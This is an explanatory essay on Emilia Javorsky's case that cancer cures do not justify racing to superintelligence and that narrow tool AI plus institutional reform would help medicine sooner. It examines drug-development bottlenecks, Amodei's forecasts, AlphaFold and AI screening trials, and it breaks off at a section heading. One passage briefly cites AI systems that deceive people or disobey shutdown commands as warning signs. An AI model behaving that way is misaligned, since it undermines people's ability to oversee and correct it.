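# Emilia Javorsky's case against building superintelligence and for AI as a tool

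## Who is Emilia Javorsky, and what is she arguing for?

Emilia Javorsky is a physician-scientist who directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. She argues that companies should not race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, and that the hope of curing diseases does not justify the race. She thinks AI made for particular problems can deliver the benefits sooner and with much less danger. She makes this case most fully in her essay *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (16 March 2026). She says she wrote it because her father died of esophageal cancer and she had a visceral reaction when technology executives began to promise a cure.

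### From medicine to AI policy

Javorsky earned her first degree at Columbia, a master's in public health at Boston University and a medical degree at the University of Massachusetts, according to Long Now Boston's *Emilia Javorsky*. She qualified as a doctor in 2014 and went into translational research, which turns laboratory findings into treatments. By January 2017 she was a research fellow at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School. There she and a colleague, Lilit Garibyan, developed a coolant that removes fat from targeted parts of the body with minimal surgery and might also help with type 2 diabetes and sleep apnea. The invention earned her a place on the Forbes list of young innovators, according to UMass Medical School's *SOM alum Emilia Javorsky on Forbes ‘30 Under 30’ list* (2017).

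She also co-founded Sundaily, a skin-health company, and was its chief scientific officer until another firm acquired it in 2020, according to the Wyss Institute's *Emilia Javorsky, M.D., M.P.H*. Since 2021, she has advised research teams at the Wyss Institute, a Harvard center for bioengineering, on animal studies, clinical trials and the route to market. One team uses Lung Chips, laboratory devices that mimic the human lung, to look for drugs against radiation injury. Researchers cannot ethically irradiate people to test such drugs, so they need a good model of the organ.

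In an interview about that project, the Wyss Institute's *Emilia Javorsky on Finding Treatments for Radiation-Induced Lung Injury*, she said she had at first assumed that if promising science never became a therapy, the science must have been wrong. Then she came to see a "maze of incentives, requirements, manufacturing challenges, and even serendipity" between the laboratory and the clinic. After a jaded period, she concluded that breakthrough science can reach patients if its developers plan for these constraints early. Her later argument about superintelligence grows out of this experience. The experience is good evidence about how new therapies reach patients in general, but her own products have not been cancer drugs. Her best-known invention is a fat-removing coolant, and her company worked on skin health.

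Javorsky says she became interested in AI in 2017, when people in biosecurity, a field that overlapped with her public health work, had started to think about AI's risks. The Austin Chronicle, which interviewed her in March 2025, reported that she began working on AI in 2018. She was the contact for the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2019) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), in which health professionals called for an international ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. Mila (2023), a Canadian AI institute, announced her as one of three speakers at a press session on FLI's letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. She was then FLI's Director of Multistakeholder Engagements.

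The Future of Life Institute (FLI) works on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its founder and chair is the physicist Max Tegmark, and its chief executive is Anthony Aguirre. Besides the Futures program, it lobbies governments in the United States and the European Union, runs public campaigns and gives grants.

### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people can, though definitions vary. Javorsky defines superintelligence, or ASI, as AI that substantially exceeds human cognitive ability across the vast majority of domains. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Tool AI helps people with particular tasks, stays under their control, and has little or no power to act on its own.

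"AGI" and "superintelligence" describe how capable a system is, while "tool" and "agent" describe how much it does without a person directing it. So a system can outperform every human at a task and still be a tool. The standard example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Researchers had failed to solve that problem for decades, and AlphaFold is not designed to do anything else.

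Javorsky usually has something even more specific in mind, which she explained to Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, on 30 April 2026 in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*. She said that progress in medicine comes from scientists who build "bespoke models" on carefully curated data to solve one problem. Her contrast between tools and superintelligence therefore combines two distinctions, narrow versus general and controlled versus autonomous. A general-purpose model that only answers a doctor's questions is general but controlled, so it is not obvious which side of her argument it falls on. Harris also used a stronger definition of superintelligence than hers, a system more intelligent and powerful than all of humanity combined. A stronger definition makes it harder to be confident about what such a system could not do.

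### The Futures program

FLI launched the program in 2023 to steer people toward the good outcomes that new technologies make possible. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Futures*, the program's staff use storytelling, worldbuilding, scenario planning, research and forecasting to explore possible futures, and try to work out which policies, decisions and institutions would lead to the better ones. In worldbuilding, participants invent a future society in enough detail to ask how it would run. A related technique, backcasting, starts from a future people want and works backward to the steps that would produce it. A course in San Francisco in February 2025 taught both techniques and had students design scenarios for 2035.

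The program has four lines of work:

- **Positive visions of technology.** FLI thinks that warnings of dystopia are plentiful and plausible hopeful futures are scarce, so it pays for and publishes the latter.
- **Traditional religions.** Most people belong to one, yet religious views are largely missing from strategic discussions of AI. In 2024 FLI published Hindu, Jewish and Islamic perspectives. The Islamic one asks that individuals and communities keep the option of refusing AI in their infrastructure, products and services.
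- **The distribution of power.** FLI wants competitive markets and strong institutions to stop advanced AI from concentrating control and wealth.
- **Resilience.** This covers tools and institutions that help societies withstand rapid change.

Javorsky told the Wyss Institute that in another life she would be a screenwriter and director, because stories are a powerful way to influence society.

The largest of the scenario projects is *Tomorrow's AI*, an interactive website that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released on 12 August 2025. It presents 13 research-based scenarios of how advanced AI could change the world, some good and some bad, and invites readers to decide which paths humanity should pursue. FLI's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* lists it alongside AI Pathways, a Foresight Institute project that includes a future built on tool AI. The format rests on an assumption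 Javorsky shares, that the direction of AI is still open and the public should have a say in it. A scenario can make a future easier to picture and criticize, but it is weak evidence that the future is achievable, because its writers choose what goes right.

FLI's grants show her preferred future more plainly. On 11 July 2024, FLI announced 16 grants for research on how AI can safely help solve specific, intractable problems around the world. Such grants start with a problem and fund research on what AI can contribute, the order Javorsky recommends for cancer. FLI announced them 20 months before her essay, so the preference for problem-specific AI was already FLI policy, and she did not devise it to answer the promise of cancer cures.

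The essay is part of the program's work, and it reads like backcasting. Javorsky starts from an outcome that nearly everyone wants, asks what stands in the way, and ends with a roadmap. She invites researchers, patient groups, funders and policymakers to revise it in workshops.

### The case in five premises

Javorsky does not number the steps of her argument. Put in order, they are:

1. AI companies use the promise of cures to justify the race to superintelligence.
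2. A shortage of intelligence is not the main obstacle to cures.
3. AI tools, together with reformed institutions, can deliver the benefits sooner.
4. Superintelligence carries systemic risks that tools do not.
5. Money and policy should therefore favor tools.

Executives hold out the prospect of cures. Javorsky quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who suggested in 2024 that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. She objects that once people believe the benefit is potentially infinite, almost any risk or expense looks worthwhile, and a regulation that slows development looks like a decision to let patients die. Harris calls this the argument from the "invisible graveyard", meaning the people a faster race might have saved.

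The executives' own claims are often more guarded than the slogan. In the clips Harris played, Amodei spoke of AI that will "help us cure cancer", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "maybe" it could one day help to cure all disease. Javorsky leaves open whether they bring up cures to fend off regulation. At best, she writes, the promise reflects over-optimism and naivety about medicine; at worst, it is a way to raise funds and shield the technology from criticism. Her argument holds in either case, because a promise can distort policy even when the person making it is sincere.

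Javorsky gives most of her attention to the next step. A bottleneck is the factor that limits the speed of a whole process, so improving anything else helps little. She writes that she has watched new therapies being developed and that intelligence, "super or otherwise, was definitely not the bottleneck." In a two-page summary of the essay, she blames poor data, regulation and incentives instead.

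It is less clear how broadly she means this claim. Speaking to Harris, she agreed that AI could massively accelerate mathematics and physics, where the rules are known, but said that biology has no such rules to work from. In the essay, however, she writes that grand societal challenges in general are rarely limited by intelligence. Her evidence is nearly all medical, so it could refute the promise of cancer cures without refuting companies' claims about the other benefits of superintelligence, such as faster economic growth.

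Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that her alternative has three parts: supporting the AI tools that already speed up parts of cancer research, supporting scientists with new ideas about the biology, and redesigning the system that decides which discoveries reach patients. The tools alone would not be enough. The summary's roadmap lists ten kinds of AI work to fund, from drug discovery to surgery, and ten blockers to medical progress, most of which involve data, money or regulation. *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), a May interview in IEEE Spectrum, presents the essay as both a critique and a source of optimism about existing AI. Javorsky describes it the same way, and told Harris that she is "super bullish" on AI in medicine. She also said that people with cancer cannot wait for a future system, even if the promise were to come true.

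In March 2025 Javorsky told The Austin Chronicle that pursuing something smarter than people depends on assuming that its makers can control it or anticipate how it will work. She said the understanding of current models, and of how to evaluate them and make them safe, is "pretty much in its infancy". In April 2026 she framed the issue as a risk-benefit analysis, as a doctor might. She argued that superintelligence brings systemic risks, including unemployment and extinction, that the tools approach does not. She called it "a false choice" to say that society must accept those risks or forgo the cures.

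She asserted that difference in risk more than she argued for it. Harris supplied the warning signs, such as AI systems that deceive people or disobey commands to shut down. Javorsky also recognizes that tools can do harm. She warned in the same conversation that American healthcare pays providers for the amount of care they give, whatever the results, and that unchecked AI in such a system will produce more of what the system already rewards. Her comparison requires only that the harms of tools be smaller and easier to correct than those of a system nobody can control.

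The conclusion is mostly about money. Javorsky puts private spending on building superintelligence at $540 billion for 2026 and compares it with the 2025 budget of the National Cancer Institute, which funds most basic cancer research in the United States, at $7.2 billion. The first sum comes from private investors and the second from public funds, so cancer research would not automatically receive whatever AI companies failed to raise. Biotechnology startups compete more directly with AI companies for capital. Javorsky says in the essay that biotech's share of funding is at a 20-year low, and in the April interview that venture funding for new biotech ideas is at a 10-year low. She infers that AI has drawn the money away.

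FLI's position goes further than a change in funding. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Javorsky's claims about medicine, if correct, remove one of the main reasons to build superintelligence quickly, but they do not justify a prohibition, since a technology can be a poor way to cure cancer without being dangerous. The case for a prohibition has to rest on the fourth premise, for which she has offered the least argument.

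## Is a lack of intelligence what holds back cancer cures?

Javorsky attacks a forecast that Amodei made in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the first 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" exists. By this he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. With such a system, he thinks, cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more. He calls this a guess and expects to be wrong about the details.

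Javorsky argues that more intelligence would run into obstacles that computing power cannot remove. Some are biological, and others are human arrangements, which people could change without AI.

### Obstacles in the biology

Mathematics and chess have complete rules that let a computer work out consequences and check its own answers, but biology does not. Evolution built the body in layers, and researchers cannot deduce how one layer behaves from the layer below. Javorsky writes that computers covering the whole Earth would take the age of the universe to simulate one person for a week. She concludes that scientists can only measure biology, not compute it. Her estimate rules out simulating a body from basic physics, but not shortcuts such as learning from known examples, which is how AlphaFold outdid decades of physics-based modeling.

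AI's recent progress in mathematics fits her distinction, because a proof needs no laboratory or patients. By April 2026, when she spoke to Harris, AI had solved some of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open and was winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. However, someone who thinks biology will come next would also have expected these successes, so they do not settle the dispute.

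Without rules, an AI has to learn from data, and medical data are poor. According to Javorsky, hospitals' electronic records exist mainly for billing, and up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate when other researchers repeat the work. A model trained on that literature would learn its errors along with its facts. The United States also has no national collection of cancer genetics and scans that researchers can search together.

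Trials take longer when a disease develops slowly. Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that most trials in cancer or Alzheimer's disease have to follow people for five or six years. People who expect fast cures often point to the COVID vaccines, which took nine months, but she said COVID was an easy case. Symptoms appear 7 to 10 days after exposure, so a trial soon shows whether a vaccine works, and scientists had already spent a decade developing the mRNA technology.

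Cancer also differs from patient to patient, and even cells in the same tumor can carry different mutations. The "Hallmarks of Cancer", a standard list of traits that tumors share, grew from 6 entries in 2000 to at least 14 in 2022. Javorsky told IEEE Spectrum that she therefore does not expect a universal cure. She hopes for personalized treatments that turn cancer into a condition people can live with.

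Finally, results in mice are a poor guide to results in people. Javorsky says 97% of treatments that cure mice fail in humans, and in the April interview she put the figure at more than 90%.

### Obstacles in the system

Some drugs stall for commercial reasons. Doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve to slow resistance, and patients take them only briefly, so sales are small. Javorsky's example is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers discovered with AI and validated in 2020 but patients still cannot get. She attributes this to the market rather than to a failure of the science. But six years is not long for a new drug, and the market does not stop every antibiotic. The US Food and Drug Administration approved two new types of antibiotic in 2025, gepotidacin and zoliflodacin, according to the agency's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026).

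Antibiotics are also an odd comparison for cancer drugs, which patients often take for months at high prices. In *F Cancer* (March 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeats a closer example from Javorsky's essay. Tanespimycin, an experimental cancer drug, was hard to make and its patent was close to expiring, so its developer could not easily justify spending more on it. No AI could have changed when the patent expired, though one might have found a cheaper way to make the drug.

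Javorsky also criticizes the FDA's standard for judging whether a drug works. It dates from 1962 and assumes one drug, one disease and one average result, so a drug that greatly helps 30% of patients can fail because its average result is too weak, and never reach them. She goes too far when she writes that the standard cannot accommodate cancers defined by their mutations. In 2025 the FDA approved several drugs for such cancers, including one for leukemia with an NPM1 mutation and one for a brain tumor with an H3K27M mutation. Her claim elsewhere that more flexible rules exist but are "chronically underused" is easier to defend.

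### Earlier promises

Technology companies have made similar promises before. IBM sold Watson, a computer system famous for winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as a way to choose cancer treatments. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* (2017) reported on an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which found that Watson was falling short of IBM's promises three years after sales began. Bio-IT World's *All The Gear But Still No Idea?* (2018) noted that a flagship Watson project that had cost $62 million had been suspended.

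The University of North Carolina's experience with IBM's Watson supports Javorsky's point about data. According to Advisory Board (2021), the university's cancer doctors assumed that Watson was "an answer machine", while IBM's engineers struggled with messy genetic data full of gaps. The two groups "talked past each other for about a year", said Norman Sharpless, who had run the cancer center, although they eventually found a use for the system. But Watson was far weaker than current AI, so its failure doesn't show whether a much more capable system would have coped with the same records.

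Javorsky also cites Calico, the company Google founded to study aging, and 13 years of AI drug-discovery startups. These examples are harder to draw conclusions from because aging takes decades and a drug can take 12 years to develop, so most of those startups have not had time to finish one.

### How much time could intelligence save?

A hypothetical example shows the force of the bottleneck argument. Suppose a drug takes 12 years from first idea to approval, and AI eliminates a fraction *f* of that time without shortening the rest. Development becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. If discovery takes 4 of the 12 years and AI makes it instant, *f* is one third, the speed-up is 1.5 times, and the drug arrives after 8 years. A tenfold speed-up needs *f* = 0.9, which leaves about 14 months for everything else, including trials.

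The FDA has begun a pilot program that aims to review selected drugs in 1 to 2 months instead of 10 to 12, but even this would cut less than a year from the 12-year timeline.

Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) extends it to research in general, partly to answer Amodei's question of how much being smarter helps. In his model, a project consists of many tasks, some for people and some for machines, and a parameter θ (theta) sets how badly the slow tasks hold back the rest. At θ = −1, overall progress is the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs, an average that the lowest values dominate. An earlier study that Jones co-wrote found a θ of about −1 for the median scientific field, though it examined teams of people, not machines.

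Suppose machines account for a third of research spending and AI becomes infinitely good at every task it performs. At θ = −1, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/(⅔ρ)², where ρ (rho) is the share of today's human tasks that people still do:

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

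The share of research tasks an AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. No matter how intelligent it is, an AI must take over slightly more than half of what human researchers do to produce a tenfold gain. Jones expects superintelligence to speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics, where nearly every task is thinking. He thinks it may speed up drug development only modestly, because experiments are a large share of the work.

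Even Jones's threshold of about half may be too low for cancer. If a third of the work became instant, the simple formula would give 1.5 times and Jones's would give 2.25, because he assumes the laboratory spends the money it saves on speeding up the remaining tasks. But more money cannot make a five-year cancer trial finish in one year.

Amodei replies that researchers can work on many discoveries at once. A long wait delays each drug, but if laboratories start ten times as many good candidates, ten times as many finish each year once the first wait is over. He also expects the wait to shrink to about a year per drug. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work: the average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to measure the benefit. They could test a much better drug faster. As a rule of thumb in statistics,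 a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients.

In the interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky responds to the idea of parallel testing by saying that "we can't scale people". Only so many patients can join trials, and only so many tumor samples exist. The American Cancer Society (2026) projects about 2.1 million new diagnoses in the United States this year, so there are many patients overall, but they become scarce when researchers divide cancers by mutation. If 50,000 people a year get a cancer and 1% of them carry the mutation a drug targets, at most 500 new patients a year could join the drug's trial.

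Better prediction could still produce more cures from the same number of patients. Suppose 3% of candidate drugs work, and better prediction raised that to 30%. Trials with the same number of patients would then find ten times as many working drugs. Javorsky cites cures that worked in mice but failed in people to show how hard biology is, but those failures also show how much a better predictor would help.

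### Do the numbers hold up?

Javorsky supports her claim about intelligence by arguing that medical knowledge has exploded while cures have not. She writes that, by some estimates, the time it takes medical knowledge to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020. The Center for Humane Technology later added a correction noting that the 2011 paper usually cited for this gives no method. A 2016 paper, *The relationship between assessment methods and self-directed learning readiness in medical education*, describes the 73 days as a projection for 2020, not a measurement. The number is also hard to believe, because anything that doubles every 73 days is 32 times as large after a year.

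The volume of publications has grown quickly. *The augmented physician* (2026) distinguishes that volume from validated clinical knowledge and notes that much of the new material consists of small refinements, exploratory findings and studies of uneven quality. More papers also don't amount to more intelligence. Jones describes a "burden of knowledge" in which each researcher can master a smaller share of the total as it grows. An AI that could read and connect all of that knowledge might help most in the situation Javorsky describes.

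Javorsky's claim that cancer mortality has stayed largely flat is wrong. The US death rate from cancer fell 34% between its peak in 1991 and 2023, which averted 4.8 million deaths, according to the American Cancer Society. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) attributes the decline largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. The part due to less smoking is not evidence of progress in treatment. But five-year survival has risen from 17% to 35% for patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, as Click2Houston (2026) reported, and from 7% to 22% for liver cancer. Javorsky compared survival rates for esophageal cancer, which has improved much less than many others, and found 20% when her father was ill and 21.9% about 14 years later.

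Amodei errs in the other direction. He writes that cancer death rates have fallen about 2% a year for decades, but a 34% fall over 32 years is about 1.3% a year. At that pace, the death rate would fall 48% in 50 years and 73% in a century. Even at 2% a year, it would fall only 87% in a century. To reach his 95%, AI would have to do more than compress the past trend.

Drug approvals have been flat only recently. The FDA approved an average of about 47 new drugs a year from 2016 to 2025, compared with 38 a year over the whole period since 2007. Those averages imply roughly 30 a year from 2007 to 2015, so the rate rose by more than half. Since 2016 it has fluctuated without a trend, with 46 approvals in both 2017 and 2025. These figures cover all diseases, and a drug that adds a few weeks of life counts the same as a cure.

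Javorsky also said that medicine has yet to cure any complex chronic disease. In its corrections, the Center for Humane Technology lists two exceptions, hepatitis C and some types of leukemia. Hepatitis C is compatible with her view, since it is an infection and she had already said that infections are easier, but leukemia is harder to reconcile with her view because it is a cancer.

A weaker version of her contrast still holds. Research output has grown faster than patients' survival, so more research does not automatically produce cures. That is a good reason to doubt easy promises, but it does not show that better research would make no difference.

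### What the $540 billion would otherwise buy

Javorsky compares the $540 billion AI build-out with the National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget, which is 1.3% as large. The comparison has two weaknesses. First, she calls the larger sum spending on superintelligence, but in her interview with the Center for Humane Technology she included the associated infrastructure. The same data centers run today's chatbots and coding assistants, and can run the medical AI she favors. Second, spending on AI computing and spending on medicine overlap. Fortune's *The U.S. just bet $1 billion that AI supercomputers can turn most* (2025) describes a partnership between the Department of Energy and the chipmaker AMD that has cancer treatment among its aims, though it is a tiny part of the total.

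The comparison also leaves out what drug companies spend on their own research. And building fewer data centers would not necessarily benefit medicine. Large technology companies pay for many data centers from their profits, and they could return the money they saved to shareholders or spend it on something else.

Harris suggested redirecting a third of the $540 billion, which would be 25 times the institute's budget. Javorsky herself says cancer research is short of patients, samples and time. Money can't buy any of these quickly, but it can buy measurements and large datasets. She told IEEE Spectrum that capital is finite and that investors put too much into computing and too little into ways to measure biology. That argument is better than comparing the totals, because it depends only on where the next billion dollars would do more good.

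### Can intelligence remove the other obstacles?

Amodei had named most of Javorsky's obstacles 17 months before her essay. Among the things that limit what intelligence can do, he lists the speed of the physical world, missing data, the complexity of living systems, and human constraints such as the rules for clinical trials. He writes that a cancer cure may have an "irreducible minimum" development time, and he is very skeptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. Javorsky criticizes the belief that raw computing power alone can cure cancer, but Amodei does not claim this in his essay.

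They disagree about whether intelligence can ease the other limits. Amodei says his critics picture AI as a tool for analyzing existing data. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs people or robots to run them, and invents new ways to measure. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as gene editing. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

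His evidence is that a small number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and that many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. This is a serious argument that talent is scarce, and Javorsky does not answer it by saying that the world has an oversupply of brilliant scientists. But he also cites the inventor of mRNA vaccines, whose work suffered for years because other scientists did not support it. Javorsky would predict this kind of case, in which the idea already existed but institutions failed to support it.

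Javorsky and Amodei both want better ways to measure living things. She would fund these directly, while he would first build an AI that could invent them. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to his essay, argues that his timetable depends on much faster experiments and better datasets. If so, work on laboratory methods would be worth funding whichever of them is right about superintelligence.

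Marcus agrees with much of Javorsky's essay, especially its attack on the idea that the right algorithm would immediately solve cancer, and he calls Amodei's claims about doubling the human lifespan deluded. But he thinks she underrates how much the algorithm matters and how far away the right one is. He quotes David Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, who says that current models are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry because they learned from human language. Marcus wants systems that reason better about chemistry, physics and biology, along with the economic reforms that Javorsky proposes. He thinks a lack of intelligence is partly what holds back cures, but that in the near term AI will help most by giving human researchers better tools.

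## What would AI built as tools do for medicine, and can it stay a tool?

Javorsky's method for building a better research tool is to start with a well-defined problem, collect accurate data that represent the full range of cases, and build a model for that problem alone. AlphaFold is the best-known tool built this way.

### AlphaFold and its data

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape determines what can attach to it. Javorsky compares a drug to a key and its target protein to a lock. Chemists who know the protein's shape can check whether the site where a drug would attach is open before they make the drug. AlphaFold learned how a protein's amino acid sequence relates to its shape from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that scientists have been filling since 1971. It holds about 240,000 structures from experiments, according to the University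 of Sussex's *The right questions for AI in biological research*. Javorsky told Harris that AlphaFold is therefore as much "a data story" as an AI story.

Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* explains that the problem had two other advantages. The answer always took the same form, a three-dimensional shape, and biologists already had ways to check it. By contrast, cancer is more than 200 diseases, no comparable archive exists, and a treatment could be anything from a pill to living cells.

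Still, the archive had been growing for decades before anyone solved the problem, so the data were necessary but not enough. The new algorithm came from Google DeepMind, which is also trying to build AGI. This fits poorly with Javorsky's remark to Harris that startups and universities, not large companies, are developing the medical tools she admires. Her roadmap names Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia among the builders of "virtual cells", computer models of living cells.

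A laboratory head writing for Cancer Research UK (2026) reports that AlphaFold's predictions doubled the number of proteins that drug researchers can try to target. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compares, among about 530,000 proteins, those that AlphaFold 2 predicted well with those it predicted badly. Where usable predictions covered the whole protein, researchers deposited 41% more experimental structures, and 64% more follow-up structures of proteins already studied. AlphaFold therefore led to more experiments instead of replacing them, but it drew researchers toward proteins that were already familiar. Javorsky wants the opposite, because she thinks science already rewards safe work too much.

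AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins bind to drugs and other molecules, a harder problem than its predecessor's. Couteiral argues in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that users can't trust its predictions the way they could trust its predecessor's, because it tends to reproduce examples from its training data. A laboratory's success on one problem is weak evidence that it will succeed on the next.

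### Tools in the clinic

Two of Javorsky's other examples follow the recipe closely. Chemists have large libraries of compounds that did or did not harm people, so a model can estimate whether a new compound is likely to be toxic. A surgeon removing a tumor needs to know whether any cancer remains at the edge, called the margin, and a model trained on images of margins can help during the operation. Both models depend on new cases resembling old ones, so they are likely to do worst on unusual compounds and rare tumors.

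Her example of cheaper treatment fits less well. In CAR-T therapy, a laboratory engineers a patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer. Because each batch serves one person, treatment costs more than $400,000. Javorsky told Harris that AI could help find cheaper ways to make it. But her roadmap's target of cutting the cost from about $500,000 to between $10,000 and $20,000 relies on using donors' cells, so that one batch can treat many patients. Most of that saving would come from the switch to donors' cells, and she does not say how much AI would add.

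The evidence is best for early detection, though accuracy figures can mislead. *Envisioning the Future of Cancer Science and Medicine*, from the American Association for Cancer Research, describes a model that found pancreatic tumors on scans with more than 94% accuracy. If a model that was right 94% of the time for both sick and healthy people checked 100,000 people, 100 of whom had a tumor, it would find 94 of the tumors and raise about 6,000 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. Only a trial under realistic conditions can show whether such a tool helps.

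*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomized trial of AI in breast screening among about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, and radiologists read most scans once and the riskiest twice. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, as ecancer reported in January 2026.

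Finding more cancers does not prove that women benefit, because some of those cancers would never have harmed them. A drop in cancers that appear between screenings would be better evidence. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial did not test whether fewer women died. It is still the strongest support for Javorsky's approach, which combines a narrow model, good images with known outcomes, and a doctor who makes the decision.

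### Where AI-designed drugs stand

As of November 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. In two large trials, about 70% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% of those on placebo. Zasocitinib also beat a rival pill, Sotyktu, in a direct comparison, Gardner (2026) reported in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*. The FDA should decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

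Zasocitinib may not count as an AI drug, however. Nimbus Therapeutics found it by combining machine learning with older physics-based simulation, and aimed it at a protein researchers already knew was a target. The company's head of research declines to call it the first approved AI drug.

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has a better claim to have come from AI, because generative AI proposed both the target and the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 milliliters in 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 milliliters on placebo. A trial of about 320 patients began in September 2026, and its main results are due in October 2029. Each patient has to take the drug or a placebo for a year, so designing drugs faster would not shorten that wait. A third candidate, an asthma antibody called GB-0895, is also in late-stage trials, but none of the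 three treats cancer.

AI-discovered drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1 trials, though the advantage may not last, as Bilodeau (2026) reported in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, which AI can learn about from large libraries of compounds. Later phases test whether a drug works, and researchers have much less evidence to work from on that question. By the FDA's estimates, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25% to 30% pass phase 3, so 6% to 7% pass all three. If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 90% and changed nothing else, the total would reach only 7% to 9%, while doubling the phase 2 rate would double the total.

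### The roadmap

Javorsky sets out her three-part plan in *The Roadmap Forward* (2026). Much of the second part, on promising areas of oncology, consists of measures that need no AI, such as reducing smoking, widening access to mammograms and colonoscopies, vaccinating against viruses that cause cancer, and ensuring a reliable supply of generic chemotherapy. These measures make it a better plan for cancer, but if it worked, tool AI would deserve only part of the credit.

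Of the ten blockers in the third part, five matter most for AI. One is that doctors mostly measure people who are already ill, so nobody has a detailed picture of healthy biology. Javorsky's model for building that picture is UK Biobank, a British project that has followed 500,000 people for about two decades, collecting scans and thousands of other measurements. She says recent headlines about predicting Alzheimer's disease ten years earlier came from applying ordinary machine learning to these data.

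A guest column in Drug Discovery Online (2026) calls UK Biobank a major achievement but argues that such projects are slow and favor cheap measurements. Genetic data may point to a protein as a target without showing whether the diseased tissue contains it. UK Biobank's half a million participants are also a small group for studying rare cancers. If a cancer strikes 5 in 100,000 people a year, the project would record about 500 cases in 20 years, and a mutation that 1% of those patients carry would appear in about five people.

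Javorsky gives the highest priority to surrogate biomarkers, measurements that stand in for outcomes that take years to observe. If a blood test showed within months whether a drug was working, a decade-long trial could finish in a few years. Tumor DNA in the blood is one candidate, but an expert in AACR's *Experts Forecast Cancer Research and Treatment Advances in 2026* says that such markers need more serious validation. Transformer points out that AI could help validate markers, but it would have to learn from trials that run at today's pace. Javorsky accepts that full validation will take at least one cycle of the disease. She would use well-founded markers before then because doctors now have so little else to guide them, though a drug can improve a marker without helping the patient.

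Researchers rarely publish failed experiments, so a model trained on published research learns mostly from successes. Javorsky would require electronic notebooks in all federally funded laboratories and reward scientists for sharing negative results. She would also standardize methods so that results from different laboratories are comparable, although she admits the field has tried this for decades with limited success.

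She also wants insurers to pay for cancer drugs based on long-term remission and quality of life, not by the dose. A company could then earn more from a cure than from years of partial treatment. But remission takes years to confirm. Someone has to cover the cost in the meantime, and an American patient may have changed insurers by then. Reliable biomarkers would make this reform much easier.

Finally, she wants the FDA to approve more drugs conditionally. A drug could go on sale after early signs that it works, but its maker would have to run further trials, and the FDA would withdraw it quickly if those trials failed. In November the FDA rejected ivonescimab for a form of lung cancer because it had not initially extended survival, according to *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* (Gardner, 2026). Conditional approval might have given patients another option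 sooner, but the drug might not have lengthened their lives.

Javorsky concedes that the FDA's accelerated approvals already work on this principle, that weak enforcement of the follow-up trials has damaged public trust, and that shorter trials can miss rare side effects. By a common rule of thumb, if none of 300 patients has a particular side effect, it could still affect as many as 1 in 100 people. If none of 3,000 does, the limit falls to 1 in 1,000.

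Most of these reforms would also make a superintelligence more useful, so they are not enough to decide which kind of AI to build. The case for building tools instead depends on tools being safer, and therefore on people being able to tell the two apart.

### Where a tool ends

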